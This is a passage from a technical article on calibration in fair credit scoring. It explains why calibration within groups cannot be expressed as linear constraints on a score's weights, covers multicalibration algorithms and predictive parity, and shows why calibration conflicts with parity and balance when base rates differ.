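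To find the calibrated score nearest to a given one, the bank has to search among these divisions. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that computing the exact distance to the nearest calibrated score is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is still NP-hard if either all types are equally common or each type's outcome is certain, but Qiao gives an efficient algorithm for cases where both are true. By contrast, the bank can use standard linear programming to quickly find the nearest score that satisfies a given list of linear constraints.

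### Tolerances and exceptions

Allowing a small error doesn't restore linearity. The expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average over everyone of the gap between a person's score and the outcome rate among people with that score. The midpoint (0.35, 0.45, 0.7) has an error of 0.13, while the two scores it lies between have an error of zero. For any tolerance below 0.13, the set of acceptable scores therefore includes those two scores but not their midpoint.

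Błasiok and colleagues show that expected calibration error can jump when the score barely changes. In their example, two types are equally common, and one always has the outcome while the other never does. A score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated. If the score changes to 0.501 for the type that always has the outcome and 0.499 for the other, the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499.

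They propose measuring the average distance to the nearest calibrated score instead, which is only 0.001 here. But this measure doesn't make the three-type problem linear either, because the midpoint (0.35, 0.45, 0.7) is 0.13 away from each of the five calibrated scores.

The degenerate cases are mostly models with only one calibrated score. This happens if everyone in a group has the same outcome rate, or if the model is too simple to produce the other calibrated scores. Suppose the three types, with outcome rates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, have a single feature x equal to 0, 1 and 2, and the score is θx + b. If θ isn't zero, each type gets a different score, so calibration requires the scores to equal the outcome rates. They can't, because these rates don't rise in equal steps. The only calibrated score of this form therefore has θ = 0 and b = 0.5, and these two linear equations express calibration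 exactly.

The exception fails if the rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, because θ = 0.3 and b = 0.2 then also gives a calibrated score. The midpoint between this score and the constant score, θ = 0.15 and b = 0.35, gives scores of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, which are not calibrated.

### Averages of calibrated scores

With a continuous feature such as income, there can be infinitely many calibrated scores, so counting them no longer proves the claim. The bank can produce a calibrated score by picking any function of the features, such as income in whole thousands, and giving each person the repayment rate among people with the same value. In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) search for a calibrated mixture of several models. Minimizing the calibration error alone doesn't give a unique answer, so they also reward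 accuracy.

A theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, covers the infinite case too. It states that any weighted average of distinct calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated, provided that at least two of them have positive weight. The proof needs one consequence of calibration. Among people with score s, the average label is s, so the average of s × Y is s². Averaging over all scores gives

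E[SY] = E[S²].

Now take two scores S₁ and S₂ that are calibrated in the same group, and let M = wS₁ + (1 − w)S₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1. Applying the equation to each score gives

E[MY] = wE[S₁²] + (1 − w)E[S₂²].

Expanding the square of M gives the same expression with a term subtracted:

E[M²] = wE[S₁²] + (1 − w)E[S₂²] − w(1 − w)E[(S₁ − S₂)²].

Therefore, E[MY] − E[M²] = w(1 − w)E[(S₁ − S₂)²]. This difference would be zero if M were calibrated, but it is positive unless the two scores agree for almost everyone. In the three-type example, E[MY] is 0.293 and E[M²] is 0.272.

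In the example, the midpoint of one pair of calibrated scores is uncalibrated. The theorem extends this to every point between any two different calibrated scores. A line therefore contains at most two calibrated scores, because if it contained three, the middle one would be a weighted average of the other two. If two different scores satisfy a list of linear equations, so does every score on the line through them, and at most two of those are calibrated. So if a list of linear equations admits only calibrated scores, it admits just one.

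The averaged score is predictably underconfident. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, describes two calibrated doctors, one who sees only a patient's MRI scan and one who sees only the blood test. Both put the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.9. The average is also 0.9, but someone who saw both results would be more confident. If half of such patients are healthy and the two tests err independently, each test multiplies the odds by 9, so the combined odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988.

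Satopää traces the theorem to 1995 work by Philip Dawid and others on pairs of forecasts of yes-or-no events, and extends it to any numerical outcome, such as sales or economic growth. The averaged forecast still has the right mean but varies too little.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures the underconfidence. For a broad family of error measures, a fixed-weight average of calibrated forecasts has a lower error than its probabilities imply, and the difference is twice the expected disagreement between the forecasts. In the three-type example, the probabilities (0.35, 0.45, 0.7) imply a mean squared error of 0.228, but the actual error is 0.185. The difference, 0.043, is twice the gap between E[MY] and E[M²]. Krüger also shows that averaging the quantiles of calibrated forecasts, a popular alternative for continuous outcomes,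 generally does not preserve calibration.

The theorem would be false if the weights could differ from person to person. In another of Satopää's examples, two forecasters predict whether a fair die will land on an even number. One learns only whether it landed on 1, and gives a probability of 0 if so and 3/5 otherwise. The other learns only whether it landed on 6, and gives 1 if so and 2/5 otherwise. A calibrated combination is 0 after a 1, 1 after a 6, and 1/2 after any other roll. This is always a weighted average of the two forecasts, but the weights change with the roll. Such combinations don't help with linear constraints, because taking the midpoint between the weights of two linear scores averages the scores in the same proportions for everyone.

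Choosing at random between calibrated scores also gives a calibrated score. Suppose the bank flips a coin for each applicant and reports the score from either (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Among people who receive 0.5, the three types are equally common, so half repay. Those who receive 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 also repay at the stated rate, so the reports as a whole are calibrated. Averaging the two scores instead produces numbers, such as 0.35, that match no type's repayment rate.

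### A quadratic equation in the weights

The equation E[SY] = E[S²] also shows how calibration becomes nonlinear in θ. The left side multiplies the score by a label that doesn't depend on the weights, while the right side multiplies the score by itself.

To write this out for one group, add b to the end of the weights and a feature equal to 1 to everyone's features. The score is then S = w·x. Let c be the vector E[xY] and let Q be the matrix E[xxᵀ], with both averages taken over the group. The condition becomes

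w·c = wᵀQw.

If no feature is an exact linear combination of the others in this group, the solutions form the surface of an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. This surface passes through the zero vector and Q⁻¹c, the group's least squares weights. A straight line meets it at most twice, and the midpoint of any two distinct points on it lies inside. For calibration within groups, the same weights must lie on every group's surface.

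In the one-feature example with rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, we can measure x from its average, so that it is −1, 0 or 1. Mean calibration then requires b = 0.5. Substituting the score 0.5 + θx gives

E[SY] − E[S²] = ⅔ × θ × (0.3 − θ).

This is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 0.3, the two calibrated scores found above.

In general, though, the quadratic condition is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. For the three types with rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the scores that satisfy both it and mean calibration form a circle centered at (0.35, 0.45, 0.7). The five corners of the pentagon lie on this circle, but so does (0.55, 0.3, 0.65), which is off by 0.23 on average. That score is worse calibrated than the midpoint, which satisfies only one of the two equations.

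Full calibration requires E[g(S)Y] = E[g(S)S] for every function g. Setting g(S) = 1 gives mean calibration, which is linear in the weights. Setting g(S) = S gives the quadratic condition, and g(S) = S² gives a cubic one. With three types, these three equations guarantee full calibration, because a quadratic function can take any chosen values at three different scores. With more types, calibration may require equations of higher degree. For balance, the multipliers that take the place of g(S) depend only on a person's group and label, so each equation stays linear.

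### Normally distributed scores

For normally distributed scores, the quadratic condition has a simple meaning. Suppose the bank treats the linear score as log-odds, as in logistic regression. In one group, the scores of positives have mean m⁺, those of negatives have mean m⁻, and both have variance v. The log-odds of repayment among people with score s are the log-odds of the base rate plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities at s. This gives

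log(π/(1 − π)) + ((m⁺ − m⁻)/v) × (s − (m⁺ + m⁻)/2).

Calibration requires this expression to equal s for every s. The coefficient of s must therefore be 1, and the remaining terms must cancel:

m⁺ − m⁻ = v and (m⁺ + m⁻)/2 = log(π/(1 − π)).

The gap between the class means must equal the variance, and their midpoint must equal the log-odds of the base rate. For example, with a base rate of 0.8 and a variance of 4, the midpoint is 1.39 and the class means are 3.39 and −0.61. Groups with different base rates need different midpoints, so their scores can't satisfy both calibration and balance.

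Researchers in speaker recognition use the same result for systems that judge whether two recordings come from the same person. These systems report a log-likelihood ratio, which is the log-odds without the contribution of the base rate. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) starts from the fact that a calibrated log-likelihood ratio of x must be eˣ times as common among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs. Multiplying a normal density by eˣ gives a curve of the same shape, shifted by the variance. So if the log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed for different-speaker pairs, they are also normally distributed for same-speaker pairs, with the same variance and the opposite mean. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) states this as a proposition, with means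 μ and −μ and a variance of 2|μ|, which is the gap between the means.

In terms of the weights, the condition on the midpoint is linear but the condition on the gap is not. If the features are normal with covariance matrix Σ in both classes, and δ is the difference between the classes' average features, the gap condition is

θ·δ = θᵀΣθ.

For example, take two independent features with variance 1 and a base rate of 0.5. The average features are (1, 1) for positives and (−1, −1) for negatives, so δ = (2, 2), and b must be zero. The gap condition is then 2θ₁ + 2θ₂ = θ₁² + θ₂². Its solutions form a circle centered at (1, 1), and every point on it gives a calibrated score. The table compares three of these points with the center. A ranking accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance.

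| Weights | Gap between class means | Variance | True log-odds at a score of 1 | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.92 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.92 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.98 |

The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) each use one feature. Their midpoint, (1, 1), uses both and ranks people better than either, but it is underconfident. A score of 1 should mean a 73 percent chance of repayment, but the actual rate is 88 percent. The quadratic condition rules out the midpoint. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns averages of probabilities and the midpoint averages log-odds.

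The score with weights (2, 2) is twice the score with weights (1, 1), so the two rank people identically, but only (2, 2) is calibrated. No constraint of the form Cθ = 0 can hold for (2, 2) and fail for (1, 1), because if it holds for one set of weights, it holds for every multiple of them.

### Sufficiency

Sufficiency is weaker than calibration because it requires only that a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups. Linear equations can't express it either, but for a different reason.

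Suppose each group contains a single type, with an outcome rate of 0.3 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores given to groups 1 and 2. If the scores differ, sufficiency holds because the groups have no score in common. If they are equal, sufficiency fails because people with the same score have different outcome rates depending on their group. The solutions are therefore all the points in the plane except those on the line s₁ = s₂. For example, (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) both satisfy sufficiency, but their midpoint (0.3, 0.3) does not.

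With features x₁ for group 1 and x₂ for group 2, sufficiency in this example means

θ·(x₁ − x₂) ≠ 0.

This is the opposite of the parity equation, which requires the same expression to be zero. Calibration has only one solution here, s₁ = 0.3 and s₂ = 0.6, so this is a degenerate case in which linear equations can express it.

If both groups in the example score 0.45, the bank can satisfy exact sufficiency just by raising group 2's score to 0.4501, a difference no applicant or loan officer would notice. This isn't enough for calibration, which also requires each score to match an outcome rate.

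When the groups' scores overlap, sufficiency demands more. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) considers a linear classifier that must be calibrated in two environments, meaning two versions of the data distribution. It notes that the log-odds of the outcome must then be the same in both environments at every score. For normal scores, we can apply the earlier formula for log-odds to each group. The coefficient of s has to match across groups, so the ratio of the class gap to the variance must be the same. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the differences between class averages in the two groups, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, this requires

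(θ·δ₁)(θᵀΣ₂θ) = (θ·δ₂)(θᵀΣ₁θ),

which is cubic in the weights.

Under strong assumptions, the cubic equation reduces to a linear one. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 0.5 and the same covariance matrix, and their average features are δ₁/2 and −δ₁/2 in group 1 and δ₂/2 and −δ₂/2 in group 2. The variances then cancel, and sufficiency holds exactly when θ·(δ₁ − δ₂) = 0. Balance requires the same equation here. If the covariance matrices differ, the variances generally do not cancel, and a bank that imposes the linear equation can satisfy balance while equal scores correspond to different repayment rates in the two groups.

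## Which parts of calibration are linear, and how the rest is reached

Calibration as a whole has no linear equivalent, but some of the weaker conditions that it implies are linear. We can find them by writing the equation for full calibration, E[g(S)Y] = E[g(S)S], in terms of the error Y − S. With w in place of g, it becomes, in each group a,

E[(Y − S) w(S) | A = a] = 0 for every function w.

For example, if w is 1 for people who score 0.7 and 0 for everyone else, the equation requires 70 percent of those people to have the positive outcome. A score with finitely many values is therefore calibrated if it satisfies the equation for every w that is 1 at one of those values and 0 at the rest, though satisfying it for a single w guarantees only part of calibration.

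*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) arranges these parts in a hierarchy. It multiplies the error Y − S by a weight c(x), which depends on the features and picks out a subpopulation, such as women over 60, and by a weight w(S), which depends on the score. The set of functions allowed for w determines how strong the condition is.

| Weights on the error Y − S | Name | Equations for a linear score |
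|---|---|---|
| 1 for one group, 0 for the others | Mean calibration | Linear |
| Any c(x) from a chosen collection | Multiaccuracy | Linear |
| c(x), and c(x) times S | Degree-2 multicalibration | Quadratic |
| c(x) times powers of S up to the (k − 1)th | Degree-k multicalibration | Polynomials of degree up to k |
| c(x) times any function of S | Full multicalibration | No linear equivalent |

### Mean calibration and multiaccuracy

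For a linear score, mean calibration is the equation θ·μₐ + b = πₐ, one for each group, where μₐ holds the group's average features and πₐ is its base rate. In the three-feature example the two equations are

2θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ + 1.5θ₃ + b = 0.5 and 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ + 2θ₃ + b = 0.25.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₃ = 0.25. The left side is the same as in the parity equation, but the right side is the difference in base rates instead of zero. Unlike parity, mean calibration also constrains the intercept.

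Multiaccuracy extends mean calibration to any collection of subpopulations, including overlapping ones. Suppose a bank has four equally common types of applicant. Women up to 60 repay at a rate of 0.8, women over 60 at 0.6, men up to 60 at 0.5, and men over 60 at 0.1. Write S₁ to S₄ for their scores, in that order. To be right on average about women, the bank needs S₁ + S₂ = 1.4. To be right on average about people over 60, it needs S₂ + S₄ = 0.7. In general the equation for a subpopulation c is

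θ·E[c(x)x] + b E[c(x)] = E[c(x)Y],

and the bank can compute all its coefficients before it chooses any weights.

The scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2) satisfy both of the bank's equations, but three of the four types get a score that differs from their repayment rate. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which everyone in a group has a probability of one half, but the model gives half of them a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. The average score is right, even though people with the same probability get different scores.

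A linear score with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so adding subpopulations helps only until there are d + 1 independent equations, which determine the score. If the functions c are the features and a constant, the only solution is the ordinary least squares fit.

### The first nonlinear step

Degree-2 multicalibration also requires E[c(x)S(Y − S)] = 0 for each subpopulation c. Every calibrated score satisfies this condition over the whole population. The condition is quadratic in S rather than linear, but it rules out the invented distinction.

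If p is a person's true probability and E is the average within one subpopulation, the condition becomes E[Sp] = E[S²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[Sp]² is at most E[S²]E[p²], so E[S²] is at most E[p²]. Multiaccuracy already makes the averages of S and p equal, so the scores can't have a higher variance than the true probabilities. If everyone in the subpopulation has a true probability of one half, everyone must score one half. Among the bank's women, the scores 0.9 and 0.5 have a mean square of 0.53, while the true rates of 0.8 and 0.6 have a mean square of 0.50, so degree-2 multicalibration rules out these scores.

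Nobody can check the inequality directly, because the bank's records show who repaid but not each person's probability of repaying. But the two conditions that imply it involve only scores and outcomes, so an auditor can estimate both from the records. Gopalan and colleagues also show that a degree-2 multicalibrated score predicts the true probabilities at least as well, in squared error, as any single function in the collection.

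They recommend low degrees mostly because full multicalibration needs so much data when the label has several classes. Suppose the label has three classes and the bank wants to halve its tolerance for violations of a low-degree condition. Their upper bound on the number of cases needed grows by a factor of 16 if the bank trains for that condition directly, and by a factor of 65,536 if it meets the condition by training for full multicalibration. The saving is smaller with a yes-or-no label. But a low degree leaves some miscalibration in place, as with the scores (0.55, 0.3, 0.65) in the three-type example.

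### What ordinary fitting already achieves

A lender rarely has to impose mean calibration, because common fitting methods produce it unasked. Logistic regression turns the log-odds θ·x + b into a probability S and minimizes the sum of −Y log S − (1 − Y) log(1 − S) over past borrowers. The derivative of this loss with respect to the log-odds is S − Y, so its derivative with respect to the weight θⱼ is (S − Y)xⱼ. At the minimum, these derivatives add up to zero for every feature:

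Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0.

If feature j is an indicator for group 1, the sum covers only group 1, so the group's fitted probabilities must add up to its number of repayers. For the imaginary bank with 480 repayers among 600 people in group 1, they add up to 480, whatever other features the model contains. Least squares has the same property. In logistic regression, the probabilities are a nonlinear function of the weights θ, so mean calibration isn't a linear equation in θ, but the fit still satisfies it.

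This requires the features to include the group indicator or have a linear combination that equals it. If the software penalizes large weights with a term (ρ/2)θⱼ², the sum equals ρθⱼ instead of zero, so a strong penalty makes the group's average inaccurate. The equation holds for the training data, but new applicants will differ by chance or because the population has changed.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, examined how close ordinary training comes to full calibration. They defined the calibration gap as the expected calibration error with outcome rates taken separately in each group. Their main theorem bounds this gap in terms of the score's excess loss, which is how much worse the score predicts than the best possible score that uses both the features and the group. With squared error, the gap is at most four times the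 square root of the excess loss. The same bound holds for violations of sufficiency.

For squared error and calibration alone, a short argument gives a better constant. Let p be the true probability given a person's features and group. The excess loss is then E[(S − p)²]. The calibration gap first averages S − p over people with the same score and group, where positive and negative errors can cancel, so it is at most E|S − p|, which is at most the square root of E[(S − p)²]. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore limits the gap to 0.1.

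The bound is proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so the excess loss must fall by a factor of four to halve the bound. Liu and colleagues prove that this slow rate is unavoidable in the worst case. They construct problems in which the excess loss shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training cases, but no learning method can make the calibration gap shrink faster than one over the square root of that number. The bound is also weaker for small groups, because all of the excess loss might fall on one of them. If a group makes up 4 percent of the population, an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the group's calibration gap is at most 0.5.

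More data removes only one source of excess loss. Excess loss also arises when the model is too simple to follow the true probabilities, or when the group matters for the outcome but can't be determined from the features. For example, suppose two equally large groups have identical features but repay at rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The best score that doesn't use the group is 0.4 for everyone, which is off by 0.1 in both groups however much data is used. The excess loss is 0.01, so the short argument's bound is exact here.

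In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues fitted logistic regression to census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars. They divided the scores into tenths and compared outcome rates by gender and by race. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped in every tenth, even when the model could not use the group attribute. This is fairly weak evidence of equality, since small groups have wide intervals. The trend with sample size is more convincing, because the sufficiency gap for race fell toward zero as the training set grew, which the theorem predicts.

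The gap in separation did not shrink with more data, and Liu and colleagues prove that it can't as long as base rates differ and the outcomes are partly unpredictable. A small calibration gap does not show that a score is any good, because a score that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated. They conclude that calibration is a suitable fairness criterion only where unconstrained learning would already be acceptable.

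### Fixed bins and moving bins

Suppose the bank sorts applicants into bins by a fixed rule and then chooses one score vₖ for everyone in bin k. Calibration in a group then requires vₖ times the number of the group's members in bin k to equal the number of those members who repay, which is a linear equation in vₖ. With two groups there are two equations for each vₖ, and both can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate in that bin. Otherwise the bank has to give the groups different scores or sort applicants differently.

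A linear score can satisfy similar equations for fixed bins. Membership of such a bin is a fixed function c(x), so requiring the average score in each bin to match the outcome rate is a case of multiaccuracy. But the bins should contain people with similar scores, and they may no longer do so once the weights change. For example, the three types who repay at rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 might currently score 0.3, 0.45 and 0.7. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, the equations are S₁ + S₂ = 0.6 and S₃ = 0.9. The scores (0, 0.6, 0.9) solve these equations, but type 2 now belongs in the upper bin. After re-sorting, the lower bin has an average score of 0 and a repayment rate of 0.2, and the upper bin has an average score of 0.75 and a repayment rate of 0.65, so neither bin satisfies the requirement.

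The bank could add inequalities that keep types 1 and 2 below 0.5 and type 3 above it. The whole problem is then linear for that assignment of people to bins. But each assignment gives a different problem, and there are far too many to try them all.

### Audit, correct, re-bin

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this search by correcting the scores repeatedly and letting the bins change as they do. Their goal is multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every set of a large, possibly overlapping collection, such as all the sets that four yes-or-no attributes can define. Calibration within a broad group can hide differences between its members. If half of a group will certainly repay and the other half certainly won't, a score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, even though it gives the good borrowers no advantage. Multicalibration rules out this score if the collection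 includes the good borrowers as a set.

The algorithm starts by giving everyone a score, such as 0.5, and divides the range of scores into narrow bins. A category consists of the members of one set whose scores fall in one bin. The auditing step looks for a category whose average score differs from its outcome rate by more than a tolerance α. The correcting step subtracts the average score from the outcome rate and adds the result to the score of everyone in that category, keeping scores between 0 and 1. Some people now fall in other bins, so the algorithm forms the categories again and repeats the audit.

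Suppose the collection for the four types of applicant contains two sets, women and people over 60, with bins 0.1 wide and a tolerance of 0.05. In the first round, all women score 0.5 and repay at a rate of 0.7, so the algorithm raises their scores by 0.2. This splits the people over 60 into two categories, since the women among them now score 0.7 and the men still score 0.5. In the second audit, men over 60 score 0.5 but repay at a rate of 0.1. The algorithm can single them out even though neither "men" nor "men over 60" is in the collection.

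| Correction | Women up to 60 | Women over 60 | Men up to 60 | Men over 60 | Mean squared distance from true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.065 |
| Women: +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Over 60 with score 0.5: −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Over 60 with score 0.7: −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Women with score 0.7: +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

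The last column shows why the process stops. Suppose a category has m people whose scores are too low by Δ on average. Raising them all by Δ changes their total squared distance from the true rates by −2mΔ² + mΔ² = −mΔ². Every correction therefore brings the scores closer to the true rates overall, even if it makes some individual scores worse. Scores that start at 0.5 have a mean squared distance of at most 0.25. If each corrected category contains at least 1 percent of the population and is off by more than 0.1, each correction lowers this distance by more than 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections. The argument would fail if very small categories also had to be corrected, but the paper's definition of multicalibration exempts them.

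For multiaccuracy, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same loop without the bins. They note that this makes the problem a linear program and that the loop is a standard way to solve it. With bins, the loop still terminates, but the final score is no longer linear in the features. It is a starting score followed by a list of corrections, such as "add 0.2 for women with a score near 0.5", and each correction depends on the ones before it.

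On real data, the auditor must estimate each category's outcome rate from a sample. Earlier corrections determine which categories the auditor examines next, so an auditor who reuses the same sample is likely to start correcting chance fluctuations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the estimates, a technique from data privacy research. The number of cases they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. It grows in proportion to the number of sets if the auditor checks each one, and they show that doing much better is, in general, as hard as a well-known learning problem that computer scientists believe is intractable.

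Multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Starting from any existing model, the bank can reach a tolerance of α while raising the mean squared error by less than 6α. For α = 0.01 this bound is 0.06, which would be a large increase for many credit models. But the proof shows that whenever the corrections change the scores a lot, the scores become more accurate.

### Predictive parity for decisions

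For yes-or-no decisions, the natural counterpart of calibration is predictive parity. The repayment rate that it equalizes, the one among accepted applicants, is the precision of the decisions. Write h for the probability that the bank accepts an applicant. The precision in group a is

E[Yh | A = a] / E[h | A = a].

The numerator and denominator of precision are both linear in h, but their ratio is not, and the average of two rules that satisfy predictive parity can violate it. The imaginary bank with the two-valued score could accept only the people who score 0.9, for a precision of 0.9 in both groups. It could also accept only those who score 0.5, for a precision of 0.5 in both. If it flips a coin for each applicant to choose between the two rules, it accepts everyone with probability one half, and the precision in each group equals the group's base rate, which is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.6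 in group 2.

The two rules have different precisions, and this is what causes the trouble. If the bank fixes a common precision c in advance, multiplying by the denominator gives

E[(Y − c)h | A = a] = 0

in each group, which is linear in h. With c = 0.85, the bank can accept everyone who scores 0.9, together with 43 percent of the people in group 1 who score 0.5 and 5 percent of those in group 2. Group 1 has more room for risky applicants because many more of its members score 0.9. The equation is also linear in θ if the bank accepts people with probability θ·x + b, but not if it applies a threshold to a linear score.

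The bank doesn't know the right value of c, so it has to search for it. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) require the precision in every group to lie between ℓ and u, which means E[(Y − ℓ)h] ≥ 0 and E[(Y − u)h] ≤ 0. They solve this linear problem for a series of intervals and keep the most accurate result. If the lowest precision must be at least 80 percent of the highest, with a slack of 0.01, this means solving 80 problems. Each further criterion of this type multiplies the number again, so two criteria require thousands.

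Celis and colleagues tested their method on the false discovery rate, which is one minus the precision. On German credit data with about 1,000 people, it raised the ratio of the rates for men and women to about 0.99, while the other methods they tested reached about 0.85 at best. Their census income data are a weaker test, because an unconstrained classifier already had a ratio of 0.84. When they also constrained selection rates on the census data, their method kept both ratios above 0.7, which no competing method did, but it lost accuracy.

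Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, make the linear problem smaller by treating each group's true and false positive rates as the unknowns. A group's precision depends only on these two rates and its base rate. The pairs of rates that a bank can reach by randomizing between thresholds form a convex region. For a fixed common precision, a small linear program therefore finds the best rates, and an outer search tries different precisions.

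Jiang and Dobriban used this method to impose parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity together, each with a tolerance of 0.05. Accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on the COMPAS data and from 0.79 to 0.69 on ACSIncome, a US census data set that they divided into five groups. A version that chose its rates using the test labels reached only 0.62 and 0.69, so nearly all of the loss comes from the constraints rather than the method. In another test on ACSIncome, they replaced parity and equal false positive rates with a requirement that rejected people have similar outcome rates in every group, and relaxed the tolerance to 0.10. Accuracy fell to about 0.57. The gap in selection rates, which parity would have limited, doubled from 0.24 to 0.48, so imposing several criteria can make the violation of another much worse.

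### From calibrated scores to decisions

Applying a threshold to a calibrated score generally breaks predictive parity, because the mix of scores above the threshold varies by group. If half of the accepted applicants in group 1 score 0.9 and half score 0.7, the group's precision is 0.8. If a quarter of those in group 2 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.7, its precision is 0.75.

Benger and Ligett find the most accurate decisions that restore equality exactly. They require two rates to match across groups, the precision p and the false omission rate q, which is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. In a group with base rate π and acceptance rate m, the two rates must satisfy

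π = mp + (1 − m)q.

For a given m, the bank gets the highest p and the lowest q by accepting people from the top score downward and randomizing at the last score it reaches. This solves another linear program. The bank can also reach any less extreme pair on the same line by replacing some decisions with coin flips that ignore the score, which moves both p and q toward the base rate. Each group therefore has a region of achievable pairs, and the bank needs a pair in every group's region. The most accurate choice is on the boundary of the regions' overlap, and an algorithm can trace this boundary piece by piece.

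At that point, one group is usually judged by something close to an ordinary threshold, while the other gets decisions that are deliberately less informed than they could be. The method also requires knowing each applicant's group. With many groups, the regions may not overlap.

Equalizing the decisions reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. On FICO credit scores for white and Black borrowers, the most accurate unconstrained decisions had an accuracy of 0.8819, and the equalized ones 0.8676. On California income data, with men and women as the groups, accuracy fell from 0.8190 to 0.8167. The researchers had to estimate the calibrated scores for the income data, so equality was only approximate on new data, but the remaining gaps averaged less than half a percentage point.

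However, accuracy does not show which group the change harms. In the FICO data, the unconstrained precision was 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers, and the false omission rates were 0.20 and 0.13. The equalized decisions have a precision of 0.91 and a false omission rate of 0.23 in both groups. The equation for π implies that the acceptance rate for Black borrowers must fall. If 40 percent of them would repay, for example, the rate would drop from 41 to 25 percent. The share of rejected Black borrowers who would have repaid rises from 13 to 23 percent. The lender achieves predictive parity mainly by rejecting Black applicants it would otherwise have accepted.

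## Why calibration conflicts with parity and balance when base rates differ

When base rates differ, calibration requires the groups' average scores to differ, while parity requires them to be equal. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate. In the three-feature example, the base rates are 0.5 and 0.25. Parity requires a combination of the weights to equal 0, and mean calibration requires the same combination to equal 0.25, so no weights satisfy both. A more flexible model wouldn't help, because the argument uses only the averages.

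*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the argument to sufficiency, which means that people with score s have the positive outcome at the same rate f(s) in both groups. The average of f(S) in each group is then that group's base rate. Full parity would give S, and therefore f(S), the same distribution in both groups, so the base rates would have to be equal.

A bank can compromise between the two criteria. If base rates differ by 0.25 and the bank allows average scores to differ by 0.1, the averages must differ from their groups' base rates by at least 0.15 in total. *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) finds the same trade-off for a forecaster who predicts outcomes for one person after another. The forecaster sees each person's features but not their group, and an adversary picks the outcomes. Let D be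 the total variation distance between the groups' features, which is the largest difference between the groups in the share of people whose features fall in any one set of values. If the adversary also sees only the features, and average forecasts may differ by up to δ, the lowest total calibration error the forecaster can guarantee across both groups is D − δ, apart from rounding. With D = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, this error is 0.3. The result describes the worst case of the bank's problem, because the adversary can make the base rates differ by as much as D.

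The conflict arises only for calibration within groups. A score that assigns everyone the overall base rate satisfies parity and is calibrated over the whole population, as Chzhen and colleagues also note.

### The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues

Balance doesn't fix a group's average score, so its conflict with calibration takes one more step to prove. Suppose a score satisfies balance, with an average of m⁺ among positives and m⁻ among negatives in both groups. Mean calibration then gives one equation for each group. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.25, these are

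0.5m⁺ + 0.5m⁻ = 0.5 and 0.25m⁺ + 0.75m⁻ = 0.25.

The first simplifies to m⁺ + m⁻ = 1 and the second to m⁺ + 3m⁻ = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives m⁻ = 0, so m⁺ = 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, positives can average 1 only if they all score 1, and negatives can average 0 only if they all score 0, so the score must predict perfectly.

Other base rates give the same result. For a group with base rate π, the equation is πm⁺ + (1 − π)m⁻ = π, which is a line in the (m⁺, m⁻) plane. Every line passes through (1, 0), and lines for different base rates have different slopes, so they meet only there.

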